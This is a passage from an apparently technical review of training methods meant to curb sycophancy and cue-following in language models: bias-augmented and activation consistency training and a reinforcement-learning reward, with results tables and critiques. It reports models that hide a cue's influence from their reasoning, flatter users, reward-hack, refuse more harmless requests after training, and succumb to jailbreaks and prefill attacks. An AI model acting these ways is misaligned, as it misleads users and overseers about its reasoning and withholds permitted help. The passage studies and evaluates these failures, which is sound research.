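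The argument depends on which inputs count as related. The researchers checked one obvious candidate, the same question in different words. GPT-4 wrote ten versions of each of 600 questions, changing the tone or adding slang, typing errors or irrelevant context, and the researchers verified that the right answer stayed the same. They then used entropy to measure how much a model's answers varied across the ten versions. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0 bits, and one that answers A seven times, B twice and C once scores 1.16 bits.

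GPT-3.5 scored 1.01 bits, while the BCT model and the control both scored 1.10, which is slightly worse. GPT-4 scored 0.76, so there was room to improve. A reader who had seen the BCT model's reasoning on one wording of a question would therefore be no better able to predict its answer on another wording than they would be with GPT-3.5. By the researchers' own definition, BCT made the reasoning more faithful for cues like those used in training, but there is no sign that it did so more widely.

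Verbalization did not improve either. The BCT model never mentioned the user's suggestion in the answers that still followed it. For the argument cue, the rates of mention were 4% for the original model, 14% for the control and 6% for BCT, in samples of about 80 answers each. BCT therefore helped by reducing the cue's influence, and nothing suggests that it made the model more open about the remaining influence.

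The training data could hardly have made the model more open about cues. The model wrote every target without seeing a cue, so no target mentions one, and training on these targets makes the model less likely to acknowledge the user's suggestion. GPT-3.5 almost never made such acknowledgments before training. Reasoning models of the last two years often do, and the same training could make them stop.

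### Reasoning models in 2026

The cues in the 2024 suite still sway models. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) tested four of them on six model families, from half a billion to 70 billion parameters, and found that they swayed models with full chat training at rates between 4% and 98%. Google DeepMind applied BCT to its Gemma and Gemini models in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025).

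The closest thing to a replication on a reasoning model is *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (Imran, Gupta and colleagues, 2026). They ran BCT on gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, and on Llama-3.1-8B, an older open model from Meta. They trained on the argument cue and tested on six cues from the suite, with questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard question set on which neither model answered more than about a quarter correctly.

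BCT clearly reduced the effect of the argument cue in both models. On the five held-out cues, Llama improved on average but gpt-oss-20b did not, mainly because it switched to the planted answer more often after training. The planted answer is the only one of the six cues that spans two turns of conversation. The paper reports smaller gains than Chua and colleagues did and suggests that its training questions may have been too easy compared with the test. The two studies also trained on different cues, so they do not directly contradict each other. Still, the one reasoning model in this comparison did not show the transfer that made the original result attractive.

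Imran and colleagues also looked at whether the response mentioned the cue, counting only the cases where adding the cue had moved the answer to the cue's option. BCT substantially lowered this rate in both models, on the trained cue and on the average of the held-out ones. A control that trained on clean prompts alone kept the rate near its original level, so the fall came from the consistency targets. The authors call this obfuscation, meaning that the model stops mentioning a cue that still influences it. Their count is generous, as any passing reference to the cue qualifies. A few of the switches are also accidents, where the model would have changed its answer anyway. Neither problem obviously explains a drop that the control does not share. (The same paper proposes a reward-based form of consistency training that scores only the final choice and mostly avoids the drop.)

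*Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (Tang and Khanna, 2026) found a stronger version of the same thing in two larger reasoning models, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. In most of the prompts, an instruction told the model to agree with the user, who then stated something false. One of the paper's training methods, like BCT, trains the model toward its own response to the question without the pressure. Unlike BCT, it uses only questions where the pressure had changed the model's answer, and for most of these the researchers needed to know the correct answer.

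| Measure | QwQ-32B before | QwQ-32B after | R1 distill before | R1 distill after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that affirm a falsehood the model otherwise rejects | 66.6% | 0.7% | 50.4% | 2.5% |
| Reasoning that mentions the user | 99.8% | 34% | 91% | 14% |
| Harmless system instructions followed | 94.2% | 74.8% | 82.4% | 54.8% |
| Secrets kept, out of 30 | 27 | 2 | 28 | 2 |
| Agreement with a user who suggests the correct answer | 91.5% | 76.3% | 88.9% | 50.0% |

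The training greatly reduced sycophancy, and the effect carried over to other situations. It cut QwQ's rate of false agreement from 8.8% to zero when the prompt had no instruction to agree, and from 76.6% to 3.0% over three turns of pushback. But the models also began to ignore much else in the prompt, including requests to keep a surprise party secret or to avoid commas, a problem Tang and Khanna call context blindness. Scores on standard mathematics and knowledge tests barely changed, so a developer who checked only those would have missed it.

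They then changed the targets so that each one briefly acknowledged the pressure and decided to answer on the merits before giving the same clean reasoning. The training mix also included ordinary system instructions. False agreement stayed at 1.0% and 2.5%, while the reasoning mentioned the user in 99.4% and 97.8% of cases. So the earlier failure to mention the user came from how the targets were written, and was not necessary for resisting the user. This is still not full disclosure, because the acknowledgements come from a few stock phrases, and learning to write that it will not be swayed does not by itself teach a model to report when it has been.

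In the same study, training on correct answers without reasoning, as in Wei, removed the sycophancy, but the models began to skip their reasoning. Scores on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 94% to 37% in one model and 76% in the other. For models whose ability depends on long reasoning, training on answers alone looks like a worse choice than it was for GPT-3.5.

Ten further training steps on examples of false agreement brought the rate back to 65.2% on QwQ and 82.5% on the other model, so someone with access to the weights could undo the training with little compute. A hundred steps on honest answers to related questions did not cause a similar reversal.

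### Cues that are right

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, studied how BCT changes the influence of correct cues. They trained two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, with BCT and three related methods. The models answered with a letter and no reasoning, so the results are direct evidence of BCT's effect on answers but only indirect evidence of its effect on chains of thought.

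They took questions that a model got wrong without a cue and added a cue pointing to either the correct option or another wrong one. Before training, the models followed both kinds of cue more than half the time. Afterwards they followed both far less, and the drop was about the same for each. For Gemma trained with BCT, the drop across several cue positions was 1.26 times as large for correct cues as for wrong ones.

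Much of this comes from the training data. In 239 of the 1,213 training questions, the cue named the correct option. Gemma's own clean answer disagreed with the cue in 144 of those, so BCT trained the model to reject a correct suggestion in favour of its own mistake. Gupta and colleagues used the correct labels to try to repair this. They kept a target when it was right, corrected it when the cue was right and the target wrong, and dropped the remaining questions. The model then lost less of its response to helpful cues, but it also resisted harmful ones less, and the ratio fell only to 1.06. A small model that cannot judge a question may have no way to tell a good suggestion from a bad one, in which case better targets would not help much. Larger models might do better, but nobody seems to have run this experiment on them.

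In the same study, the main runs always put the suggestion before the question. The trained models resisted it well in that position but much less when it came after the options. When it came at the very end of the prompt, the BCT version of Llama followed it more than the untrained model did. Varying the position in training, as Chua and colleagues had done, made the training effective at the end of the prompt but halved its effect at the start on Llama. The training transferred weakly to five held-out cues, and hardly at all for BCT on Llama.

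The self-training control also gave mixed results. On Gemma it produced about two thirds of BCT's improvement on the trained cue, a larger share than on GPT-3.5. On Llama it made the model follow cues more. The reason is unclear, but researchers who test BCT without this control could credit the cued prompts with a change that any further training would have caused.

Self-generated targets also carry over the flaws of the model that writes them. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) applied several consistency methods to models deliberately trained to misbehave. The methods tended to reduce reward hacking (gaming a scoring rule instead of doing the task) and increase sycophancy. The increase was strongest in base models, which have had no chat training, and almost absent in instruction-tuned ones. The researchers think consistency training reinforced sycophancy because the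 affected models were already consistently sycophantic. BCT depends on the clean prompt bringing out better behaviour, so it has no better behaviour to copy from a model that flatters users whatever the prompt contains.

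## Training for the same internal activations with and without the cue

BCT trains a model on the text it writes and doesn't directly constrain the computation behind that text. *Activation consistency training* (ACT) instead trains the model to have nearly the same activations on the cued prompt as on the clean one, without specifying a response. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, published in October 2025 by Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind, introduced ACT and compared it with BCT on Google's own models. The researchers had expected that ACT would either be too hard to train or, because it acts more directly on the model's processing, clearly beat BCT. Instead, ACT was trainable and reduced sycophancy about as well as BCT. They recommend BCT overall because it is simpler to run.

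### Copying activations from the clean prompt

Before training anything, the researchers checked whether matching activations would help. They used *activation patching*, which copies activations from one run of a model into another:

1. Give the model a clean prompt, such as a sum with two possible answers, and record the residual stream at every layer and every token.
2. Give it the cued prompt, which adds that a maths expert usually picks the wrong answer. Padding at the start makes the two prompts equally long.
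3. While the model reads the cued prompt, overwrite its activations with the recorded ones.
4. Let the model write its answer without further overwriting.

The patching experiment used Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, and MMLU questions on which the user suggested a wrong answer. Patching raised the share of questions on which the model avoided the suggested option from 49% to 86%. Patching only the twentieth layer raised it to just 65%, so the cue's effect does not pass through one layer alone.

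As with the biased reasoning rate, this score has to be corrected for accidental picks. Gemma 2 2B gets 61% of the clean questions right, so if its errors were spread evenly, it would pick the suggested option by accident about 13% of the time, and a model unaffected by the cue would score about 87%. By this estimate, full patching removed nearly all of the cue's influence. The researchers attribute the remaining failures to ordinary errors or to the model attending to the cue once patching stops, and the estimate suggests that nearly all of them are ordinary errors.

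Patching can't protect a model in use, because it copies activations from the clean prompt and a real user sends only the cued one. ACT changes the model's parameters so that it produces activations close to the patched ones on its own. A steering vector leaves the parameters unchanged and shifts the activations in one fixed direction each time the model runs.

### The ACT loss

For each pair of prompts, ACT training lowers the quantity

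loss = average over t and l of ‖ h(θ, t, l, cued prompt) − sg( h(θ₀, t, l, clean prompt) ) ‖²

- h is the list of numbers in the residual stream at token t after layer l.
- θ stands for the parameters as they change in training, and θ₀ for the parameters before training began.
- ‖ ‖² is the sum of the squared differences between two lists. For the lists (2, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 3) it is 1 + 0 + 4 = 5.
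- sg, short for stop-gradient, makes the training procedure treat the clean activations as a constant.

The target activations, which come from the original model on the prompt without the cue, have to stay fixed. Otherwise, training could make the model process the clean prompt as if the cue were there, or shrink the activations on both prompts towards zero, which would minimise the loss but make the model useless. With a fixed target, the loss falls only when the activations on the cued prompt move towards it.

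The average covers only the tokens that the two prompts share at the end. The cue's own tokens have no counterpart in the clean prompt, and when the researchers tried to match every position, training became unstable. If the user's opinion comes first, the shared ending is the whole question with its options, and the cue can affect the activations there because these tokens come after it. If the opinion comes last, the shared ending may be only a few closing tokens, so ACT matches activations at far fewer positions.

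Small changes to activations can alter behaviour a lot, so the researchers multiplied the loss by 1/10,000. To test whether ACT needs to update the whole model, they updated only the second half of the layers in Gemma 2 2B. This gave a sycophancy-avoidance score of 60.0%, compared with 64.0% when they updated all layers. Accuracy on clean questions was slightly higher with the partial update, but the difference was within the margin of error.

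### ACT and BCT on Gemma and Gemini

The experiments covered four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model that was at the frontier in 2025. The training questions and the kind of cue came from Chua and colleagues, except that the user always favoured a wrong answer, whereas the earlier study picked the favoured option at random.

The researchers compared ACT and BCT with two other methods. One was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trained the model to prefer its response to the clean prompt over its response to the cued prompt. The other was supervised fine-tuning on answers that GPT-3.5 had written for the Chua study. For each method, they tried several learning rates and kept the run with the best balance of resistance and accuracy on validation data.

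In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of cued MMLU questions on which the model avoided the user's wrong suggestion. The second is its accuracy on MMLU without cues. Both have a margin of error of about one point.

| Model | Before training | Old GPT-3.5 answers | DPO | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 / 61.0 | 61.8 / 52.8 | 72.0 / 60.9 | 64.0 / 58.6 | 61.7 / 61.6 |
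| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 / 76.9 | 70.3 / 77.3 | 71.9 / 77.2 | 82.4 / 77.7 | 80.0 / 78.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 / 65.9 | 64.0 / 65.3 | 66.1 / 65.3 | 73.3 / 66.5 | 74.0 / 66.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 / 81.4 | 73.0 / 79.7 | 72.5 / 82.9 | 80.1 / 83.3 | 79.5 / 82.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 / 90.3 | 81.4 / 66.4 | 73.0 / 89.6 | 86.7 / 87.8 | 89.2 / 89.1 |

On the Gemma models, ACT and BCT both raised avoidance by roughly 10 to 15 points, and accuracy mostly held steady or rose a little. The accuracy gain after ACT is surprising because ACT never shows the model an answer. The researchers speculate that learning to ignore irrelevant text helps the model focus on what matters, or that the training prepares it for multiple-choice questions.

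The results on Gemini are much weaker. BCT gained three points, and ACT's gain was within the margin of error while accuracy fell by 2.5 points. Gemini followed few suggestions before training, so it had less room to improve. DPO did best on the smallest model but made Gemini considerably more sycophantic, and the reason is unclear.

Neither ACT nor BCT worked nearly as well as patching. After the same adjustment for accidental picks as above, the suggestion led Gemma 3 27B to the wrong option on about 26% of questions before training and 14% or 15% after either method. BCT had reduced the effect of the trained cue on GPT-3.5 to a seventh of its original size. The two studies differ in too many ways to say why BCT removed more of the effect there.

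The suggestion was always wrong in training, but the scores show no sign that the models learned to reject whatever the user proposes, since every trained model still picked the suggested option more often than accidents would explain. The comparison also has no model trained on clean prompts alone, the control that accounted for part of BCT's gain on GPT-3.5. (For ACT such a control would be pointless, because with identical prompts the loss is zero from the start.)

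The researchers also trained the models to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request. On one jailbreak test, BCT cut Gemini's compliance from 67.8% to 2.9%, while ACT cut it only to 52.2%. However, BCT also made Gemini refuse more harmless requests.

### Stale training data

Irpan and colleagues give two reasons for training a model on its own fresh responses instead of a stored set of good answers. *Capability staleness* occurs when the stored answers come from a weaker model, so training on them makes the new model less capable. *Specification staleness* occurs when developers change how they want the model to respond, but the stored answers still follow the old policy.

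The strongest evidence for capability staleness is the drop in Gemini's accuracy from 90.3% to 66.4% after training on GPT-3.5's answers. Avoidance of the suggested answer also fell, from 86.0% to 81.4%, but a less accurate model picks that answer by accident more often. After allowing for these accidental picks, the suggestion's effect on Gemini fell from about 11 points to 7, about the same as after BCT, so the old answers seem to have made Gemini less accurate without making it more sycophantic.

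GPT-3.5 was several generations behind Gemini 2.5 Flash, so this is an extreme case. Losses were uneven among the Gemma models, with eight points for the smallest and none for Gemma 2 27B. In the jailbreak experiments, the old answers came from a model only one generation back. Training on them left MMLU accuracy lower than BCT did in all three models tested, by 1.6 points for each of the two Gemma 3 models and by 0.5 points for Gemini, which is within the margin of error. Gemini also answered more of the harmless requests than it did after BCT. A developer who reuses last year's data may lose little. The researchers don't know whether the damage comes from the old model's lower ability or its different style.

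No experiment tested specification staleness, but the argument for it is strong without one. If a developer decides that the model should be more straightforward and less deferential, training on a stored dataset would keep reinforcing the old tone until someone rewrote the data. With consistency training, the developer changes how the model responds to clean prompts, and the next round of training extends the new tone to cued prompts. Any new fault in the model's clean responses would spread in the same way.

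### Recontextualization

BCT belongs to a family of methods called *recontextualization*, a term that *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* takes from Azarbal and colleagues. The trainer generates responses with a prompt that encourages good behaviour, then trains the model to give those responses to a prompt that encourages bad behaviour. In BCT, the first prompt is the clean question and the second is the same question with the cue. ACT works similarly but trains the model to match activations rather than responses, so it fits the definition only loosely.

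BCT can also reduce bad behaviour other than sycophancy. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) applied it to models that had learned to give reckless advice about extreme sports. During that training, an instruction at the start of each conversation had described the bad behaviour, so the models behaved well without the instruction. When the researchers restored it, 29% to 40% of the answers were misaligned. They then collected 200 responses that each model wrote without the instruction and trained the model to give the same responses with it. The misalignment rate fell to nearly zero, and it also fell for reworded versions of the instruction.

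### Similar answers from different internal changes

ACT and BCT reduce sycophancy about equally on Gemma, so Irpan and colleagues tested whether one method is just an indirect way of doing the other. They tracked both losses while training Gemma 3 4B with each method. ACT kept the activations on the two prompts close together but hardly reduced the BCT loss. BCT reduced its own loss while the distance between activations grew.

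Two models can therefore answer alike after quite different internal changes, because many internal states lead to the same answer and BCT rewards the answer whatever state produces it. The rising distance may overstate the difference, though, because the ACT loss measures distance from the original model's activations, and some of the rise could come from ordinary drift during fine-tuning.

Gautam and colleagues compared the directions in which different training methods move the activations. They averaged each method's shift over 300 cued questions and measured the cosine similarity between these averages (1 means the same direction, 0 unrelated and −1 opposite). At a middle layer, ACT and two variants of it that match other internal quantities had similarities of 0.75 to 0.79 with one another. BCT's shift was unrelated to theirs at that layer and partly opposed to them at a deeper one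 (−0.22 to −0.45).

Another experiment in the paper suggests that BCT changes more than the final step of the model's processing. Blocking the shift in the residual stream at a middle layer removed the effect of training for BCT as well as for ACT. However, in the paper's sycophancy runs, BCT had left this model's biased reasoning rate unchanged at 52 points. The direction of the shift in an unsuccessful training run is weak evidence about how BCT works when it succeeds.

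### Chains of thought, other cues and a bad starting point

All of the Gemini results come from runs with thinking turned off, so they concern answers, not chains of thought. The paper also did not measure whether responses mention the cue. ACT may not do as well on long reasoning, because it constrains the activations only while the model reads the prompt. The cue stays in the prompt, and the model can attend to it at any point while writing.

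Gautam and colleagues found that this limit makes ACT ineffective against prefill attacks, in which the attacker supplies the first words of the model's response, such as an agreement to help. The model processes the prompt before it reaches those words, so its activations on the prompt are the same with and without them. The ACT loss is therefore zero, and the model learns nothing. BCT, which trains on the response, stopped the attack completely. ACT can train on a user's suggestion because it is in the prompt, but it would not address bias that develops during the reasoning.

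The Google DeepMind test also used the same kind of cue as the training, a user who suggests a wrong answer. The newer study tested sycophancy more broadly. Averaged over five open models, ACT cut the biased reasoning rate to 3% of its original value on MMLU with a suggested wrong answer, while BCT cut it only to 95%. BCT probably got too little training in this study, since it had worked well at Google DeepMind on one of the same models, Gemma 3 4B. On a separate set of 999 questions that Anthropic had written to test sycophancy, where 50% means no lean towards the user, the average rate was 90% before training and 80% after ACT, so most of the broader tendency to agree remained. BCT averaged 78%, but most of that improvement came from a single model.

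Like BCT, ACT depends on the model behaving well on the clean prompt. If the model gets a question wrong there, its activations leading up to the wrong answer become the target, so it learns to repeat the mistake when the cue is present. Wei's filter would discard such a question.

The problem is worse if the fault is sycophancy itself. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* tested both methods on models that had first been trained to confirm users' answers to greatest-common-divisor problems. The users were always right in that training, but the models went on to confirm wrong answers too. ACT then raised the rate of sycophancy by 18.8 percentage points on average and lowered it in only 2 of 20 runs. BCT raised it by 10.0 points on average but lowered it in 7 of 20 runs, so the increase could be chance. The clean responses of Gemma and Gemini were usually not sycophantic, which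 the researchers think explains why Google DeepMind got a different result.

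## A reward that makes the cue useless as a guide to the answer

Consistency training teaches a model to repeat whatever it does on the clean prompt, including its mistakes. A trainer who has the correct answers can instead use reinforcement learning with a reward that makes following the cue a poor strategy. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) call their version Epistemic Independence Training (EIT) in *Making Bias Non-Predictive*.

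The paper mainly concerns models that act as judges, for example by deciding which of two answers is better. Anyone could game a judge that favors an answer because the prompt claims most people prefer it. In the paper's opening example, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 correctly answers that nobody can see the Great Wall of China from space with the naked eye, then changes its answer when the prompt claims that most people believe the opposite.

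### Balanced cues

The training questions come from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with up to ten options per question. Wang and colleagues cut each question down to two options, one of them right, and added a sentence about what other people think, such as "90% of people believe option X is better". Training uses no other kind of cue. They wrote 24 templates for the sentence and drew the percentages at random from 50 to 100, so that the model would not memorize a phrase. The cue favors the right option in half of the questions and the wrong one in the rest.

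On a two-option question, a crowd that is right half the time provides no information about the answer. The same is true of the users in Wei's synthetic data, who were also right half the time, and of the random suggestions in BCT. But those methods train the model on fixed responses, whereas EIT scores the responses the model writes itself.

The same balance works for other tasks. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) applies it to sums of single-digit numbers. The user proposes an answer that is right half the time and otherwise off by up to three, and the model has to judge whether it is correct. A model that rejected every sum would score 50% on this task, but 100% on Wei's false sums.

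### The reward and the update

The reward for a response is the sum of three terms:

- **Format:** 0.1 if the response sets out its reasoning in the required form, otherwise 0.
- **Accuracy:** 1 for the right answer, 0 for a wrong one.
- **Independence:** this depends on the cue. When the cue points to the wrong option, the right answer earns a bonus γ1 and the cue's answer costs γ1. When the cue points to the right option, the right answer earns nothing extra and a wrong answer costs γ2.

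The paper sets γ1 to 0.5 and γ2 to 0.3, on the grounds that resisting a wrong cue matters more than not rejecting a right one. There is no bonus for agreeing with a right cue, because that might teach the model to follow cues in general. Leaving out the format term, the payoffs on a two-option question are:

| | Model picks the right option | Model picks the wrong option |
|---|---|---|
| Cue points to the wrong option | 1.5 | −0.5 |
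| Cue points to the right option | 1.0 | −0.3 |

The training algorithm is *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO). For each prompt, the model writes eight responses, and the algorithm compares each response's reward with the average of the eight. It makes above-average responses more probable and below-average ones less probable, in proportion to their difference from the average. A small penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from a reference copy.

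Suppose the cue is wrong, and three of the eight responses pick the right option while five follow the cue. With the format reward included, the right responses earn 1.6 each and the others −0.4, so the average is 0.35. Training raises the probability of the right responses with a weight of 1.25 and lowers that of the others with a weight of 0.75. If all eight had followed the cue, they would have earned the same reward and the model would have learned nothing from the question. GRPO therefore needs questions on which the model resists the cue at least occasionally.

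### What each strategy earns

Wang and colleagues write that under this reward "the optimal policy must ignore" the cue. They don't work out the payoffs, but the arithmetic below shows that the claim holds only when the model is fairly sure of its answers.

Let p be the probability that a model picks the right option when it pays no attention to the cue. Averaged over right and wrong cues, and again leaving out the format term, the strategies earn:

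- always following the cue: (1 − γ1)/2
- always opposing the cue: (1 + γ1 − γ2)/2
- ignoring the cue: p + [γ1(2p − 1) − γ2(1 − p)]/2

With the paper's values, following earns 0.25, opposing earns 0.60, and ignoring earns 1.65p − 0.4.

| p | Follow | Oppose | Ignore |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (a pure guess) | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 1.25 |

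Ignoring the cue earns a higher reward than opposing it only when p is above about 61%. Whenever γ1 is larger than γ2/2, a model that is purely guessing does better by choosing an answer the crowd did not pick. Here γ1 is 0.5 and γ2/2 is 0.15.

A model can also vary its strategy from question to question, and its best policy is then to pick the cued option only when it is more than about 61% confident in that option. Suppose the model is 55% sure of A and the crowd backs A. Picking A earns 0.55 × 1 − 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.325 on average, while picking B earns 0.45 × 1.5 − 0.55 × 0.3 = 0.51. The reward would train the model to switch to B, which it thinks is less likely, because the crowd backs A. The model would still depend on the cue, but in the opposite direction from sycophancy.

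The tilt disappears if γ2 is twice γ1, for example with γ1 at 0.15 and γ2 at 0.3. It also disappears if both are zero, so with balanced cues a plain reward for right answers already makes the cue useless. The extra term may still help in practice, because an untrained model is biased towards the cue and pushing against that bias could correct it sooner.

The balance also depends on having only two options. With four options, a cue that is right half the time is evidence for the answer it points to, since a random guess is right only a quarter of the time. Under the same reward, a model that guesses would earn 0.25 by following the cue and about 0.14 by ignoring it. Anyone who extends EIT to more options should therefore point the cue at a random one, as Chua and colleagues did.

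### Results on Qwen3-4B

Wang and colleagues trained two small open reasoning models from Alibaba, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, on 4,637 questions in mathematics, physics, law and chemistry. They tested the models on 432 questions in biology, computer science, economics and health. Training took little compute. It ran on two GPUs, and the reward levelled off after about 110 steps for the 4B model and 70 for the 1.7B model.

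The tests include three cues that were not in training. The authority cue adds a claim such as "Field experts recommend option X". The distraction cue adds an irrelevant personal remark, such as that someone practises karate. The position test swaps the order of the options. For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned the same models on the cued questions, with correct reasoning as the target.

The main measure is the *robustness rate*, the share of questions on which the model's choice stays the same when a cue is added. The table shows this rate for Qwen3-4B when the cue points to the wrong option or, for position, when the right answer comes second.

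| Cue | Untrained | Supervised fine-tuning | EIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd (trained) | 63.6% | 68.8% | 80.0% |
| Distraction | 40.6% | 71.1% | 79.7% |
| Authority | 68.5% | 68.8% | 72.9% |
| Answer position | 38.6% | 65.6% | 36.4% |

The researchers conclude that resistance transfers to cues that carry meaning but not to structural cues such as position. The gains were stable across three training runs with different random seeds, with average rates of 78.2% for the crowd cue, 82.1% for distraction and 73.7% for authority.

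The robustness rate counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. Before training, 36.4% of answers changed when the prompt contained a wrong crowd cue, yet accuracy fell by only 6.9 points. If every response picked one of the two options, about 22% of answers moved to the crowd's option and about 15% away from it. A wrong cue should not push a model towards the right answer, so a good part of the 36.4% was probably run-to-run variation. Some of EIT's gain therefore came from steadier answers in general.

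Accuracy shows more directly what the cues did:

| Qwen3-4B accuracy | Untrained | Supervised fine-tuning | EIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 77.0% | 82.0% | 84.4% |
| Crowd backs the right option | 83.8% | 85.2% | 91.9% |
| Crowd backs the wrong option | 70.1% | 80.5% | 83.3% |
| Authority backs the right option | 82.5% | 85.9% | 87.9% |
| Authority backs the wrong option | 73.1% | 74.2% | 75.6% |
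| Distraction favours the right option | 78.8% | 79.7% | 77.5% |
| Distraction favours the wrong option | 45.9% | 80.5% | 85.0% |

With two options, the biased reasoning rate (BRR) is the accuracy lost to a wrong cue. For the crowd cue it fell from 6.9 points to 1.1, so EIT nearly removed the effect of the cue used in training. For the authority cue it rose from 3.9 points to 8.8. With 432 questions that rise could be chance, but there is no sign that the resistance carried over to authority. The trained model was more accurate than before on questions with a wrong expert cue only because its accuracy improved in general. Some of the crowd templates in training also mentioned experts ("Experts generally agree on X"), which should have made transfer to authority easier.

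I am not sure how far to trust the impressive result for distraction. The untrained model's four distraction figures match to within a tenth of a point in the validation and test tables. The two sets cover different subjects, and the model's accuracy without a cue differs between them by 11 points, so a copying error seems likely. It is also odd that a remark about karate would change 59% of a model's answers when a false consensus changed 36%.

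The trained model also did worse when the distraction favoured the right option (77.5%) than when it favoured the wrong one (85.0%). We would expect this pattern from a reward that is slightly higher when the model avoids the cued option. The pattern does not appear with the crowd or authority cues, where the model still leans towards the cue, so this incentive had at most a small effect in training of this length.

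EIT made position bias slightly worse. The untrained model was right 93.2% of the time when the correct option came first and 47.7% when it came second. After EIT, the figures were 90.4% and 40.9%. BCT had also failed on answer order. Supervised fine-tuning did much better, with 75.0% in both positions. The published abstract of a later version, *Treat Bias as Noise*, lists authority, distraction and verbosity as the unseen cues and leaves out position.

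The comparison with supervised fine-tuning is less clear than it looks in the robustness table. Every test figure for the fine-tuned Qwen3-4B is a multiple of 1/128, so the researchers probably scored it on 128 questions instead of all 432. The margin of error would then be about seven or eight points, which is larger than EIT's lead on authority and most of the gaps in accuracy.

### Other models and more options

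On Qwen3-1.7B, EIT raised the robustness rate against wrong cues from 58.0% to 76.2% for crowd cues, from 63.9% to 77.7% for authority cues and from 62.5% to 68.7% for distraction cues. Accuracy without a cue barely changed (84.3% to 85.1%), so these gains are easier to interpret than the larger model's. Training on crowds did help this smaller model with authority cues, reducing the accuracy it lost to a wrong expert from 13.9 points to 4.6.

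Prompting was also more competitive with EIT on this model. An instruction to evaluate claims independently and verify authority raised the robustness rates to 75.4% for the crowd cue and 76.6% for the authority cue, both close to EIT, and to 75.8% for the distraction cue, better than EIT. It lowered accuracy without a cue by about two points. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, the same kind of prompt helped little, and supervised fine-tuning reduced accuracy to 52.1%, about chance level.

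Without cues, the untrained 1.7-billion-parameter model surprisingly did better than the untrained 4-billion one (84.3% against 77.0%), possibly because Qwen3-4B often ran out of tokens before it answered. Training limited responses to 1,024 tokens, and if the tests did the same, an unfinished response would count as wrong. On the validation set, the prompted Qwen3-4B scored 40.9%, worse than guessing, which also suggests that many responses contained no usable answer. If so, some of EIT's accuracy gain on the larger model may come from learning to finish within the limit.

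Wang and colleagues compared their trained Qwen3-4B with larger models that had not received this training. When the crowd cue was wrong, the trained 4B model was right 83.3% of the time, against 72.5% for Qwen3-8B and 75.2% for Qwen3-14B. Size alone seems to add little resistance at this scale. But the larger models also had no practice on the task, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of resisting cues from the benefit of training on thousands of two-option exam questions.

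The researchers also tested Qwen3-4B on MMLU-Pro questions with all ten options:

| Wrong cue, ten options | Robustness rate, untrained | Robustness rate, EIT |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd | 84.4% | 87.2% |
| Authority | 37.5% | 50.8% |
| Distraction | 91.4% | 98.4% |

The improvement carried over to the longer format, but the gain on the trained cue was only 2.8 points, and half of the trained model's choices still changed when experts backed a wrong option. Distraction had little effect on the untrained model in this format, although it had supposedly changed most of the answers with two options. This is another reason to doubt the 40.6% figure.

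### Ablations

The most useful ablation trains only on cues that point to the wrong option. The resulting model resisted wrong cues very well, but when the cue was right its accuracy was about 20% lower than the baseline's. It had learned to pick whatever the crowd did not, since with two options and a cue that is always wrong, doing so earns the maximum reward of 1.5 on every question without any knowledge of the subject.

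This problem does not affect every method that uses only wrong cues. Irpan and colleagues avoided it, probably because they trained the model to match its own response to the clean prompt. That response sometimes picked the suggested option by chance, so rejecting every suggestion would have increased the training loss. Their questions also had more than two options, so knowing that one was wrong did not reveal the answer. EIT rewards correct answers directly, so it needs the balance much more.

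In other ablations, removing the independence term lowered the robustness rate against wrong cues by roughly 15%, and removing the format reward had a smaller effect. Wang and colleagues take the first result as evidence that rewarding accuracy is not enough and that the model needs an explicit penalty for following cues. The reward values suggest another explanation. The rewards for right and wrong answers differ by 2.0 points when the cue is wrong and by 1.3 points when it is right, so the term makes the model learn more from questions on which the cue misleads it. The term also shifts the model away from the cued option in general, which would look like better robustness in a test that used only wrong cues. Setting γ2 to twice γ1 would keep the penalty without the shift, and would show how much of the gain comes from each.

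### When the experts are right

Gupta and colleagues found that consistency training made models follow cues less, whether the cues were right or wrong. To see whether EIT has the same effect, Wang and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B questions on which the expert claim always supported the correct option.

| | Untrained | EIT |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without a cue | 77.3% | 76.7% |
| Accuracy with a correct expert claim | 84.7% | 89.3% |
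| Gain from the expert | 7.3 points | 12.7 points |

The trained model gained more from correct experts than the untrained one did. This rules out the worry that EIT teaches models to reject authority outright. The researchers go further and say that EIT trains the model to verify what experts claim. But every expert in this test was right, so a model that simply deferred more would have improved in the same way. The main test, in which wrong experts cost the trained model more accuracy than they had cost the untrained one, points a little towards deference. (On these questions EIT did not improve accuracy without a cue, unlike on the main test set.)

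Training a model to verify claims instead of deferring to them, or testing whether it does, requires cases in which the evidence changes. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) uses such cases in GRPO training. Each example has six versions, combining low, medium or high pressure with the original context or an opposite one. One reward term is for holding a position under pressure, and another is for following the evidence in the context. EIT's cues never carry evidence, so the model gets no practice at telling good reasons to change its mind from bad ones.

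### Performative independence

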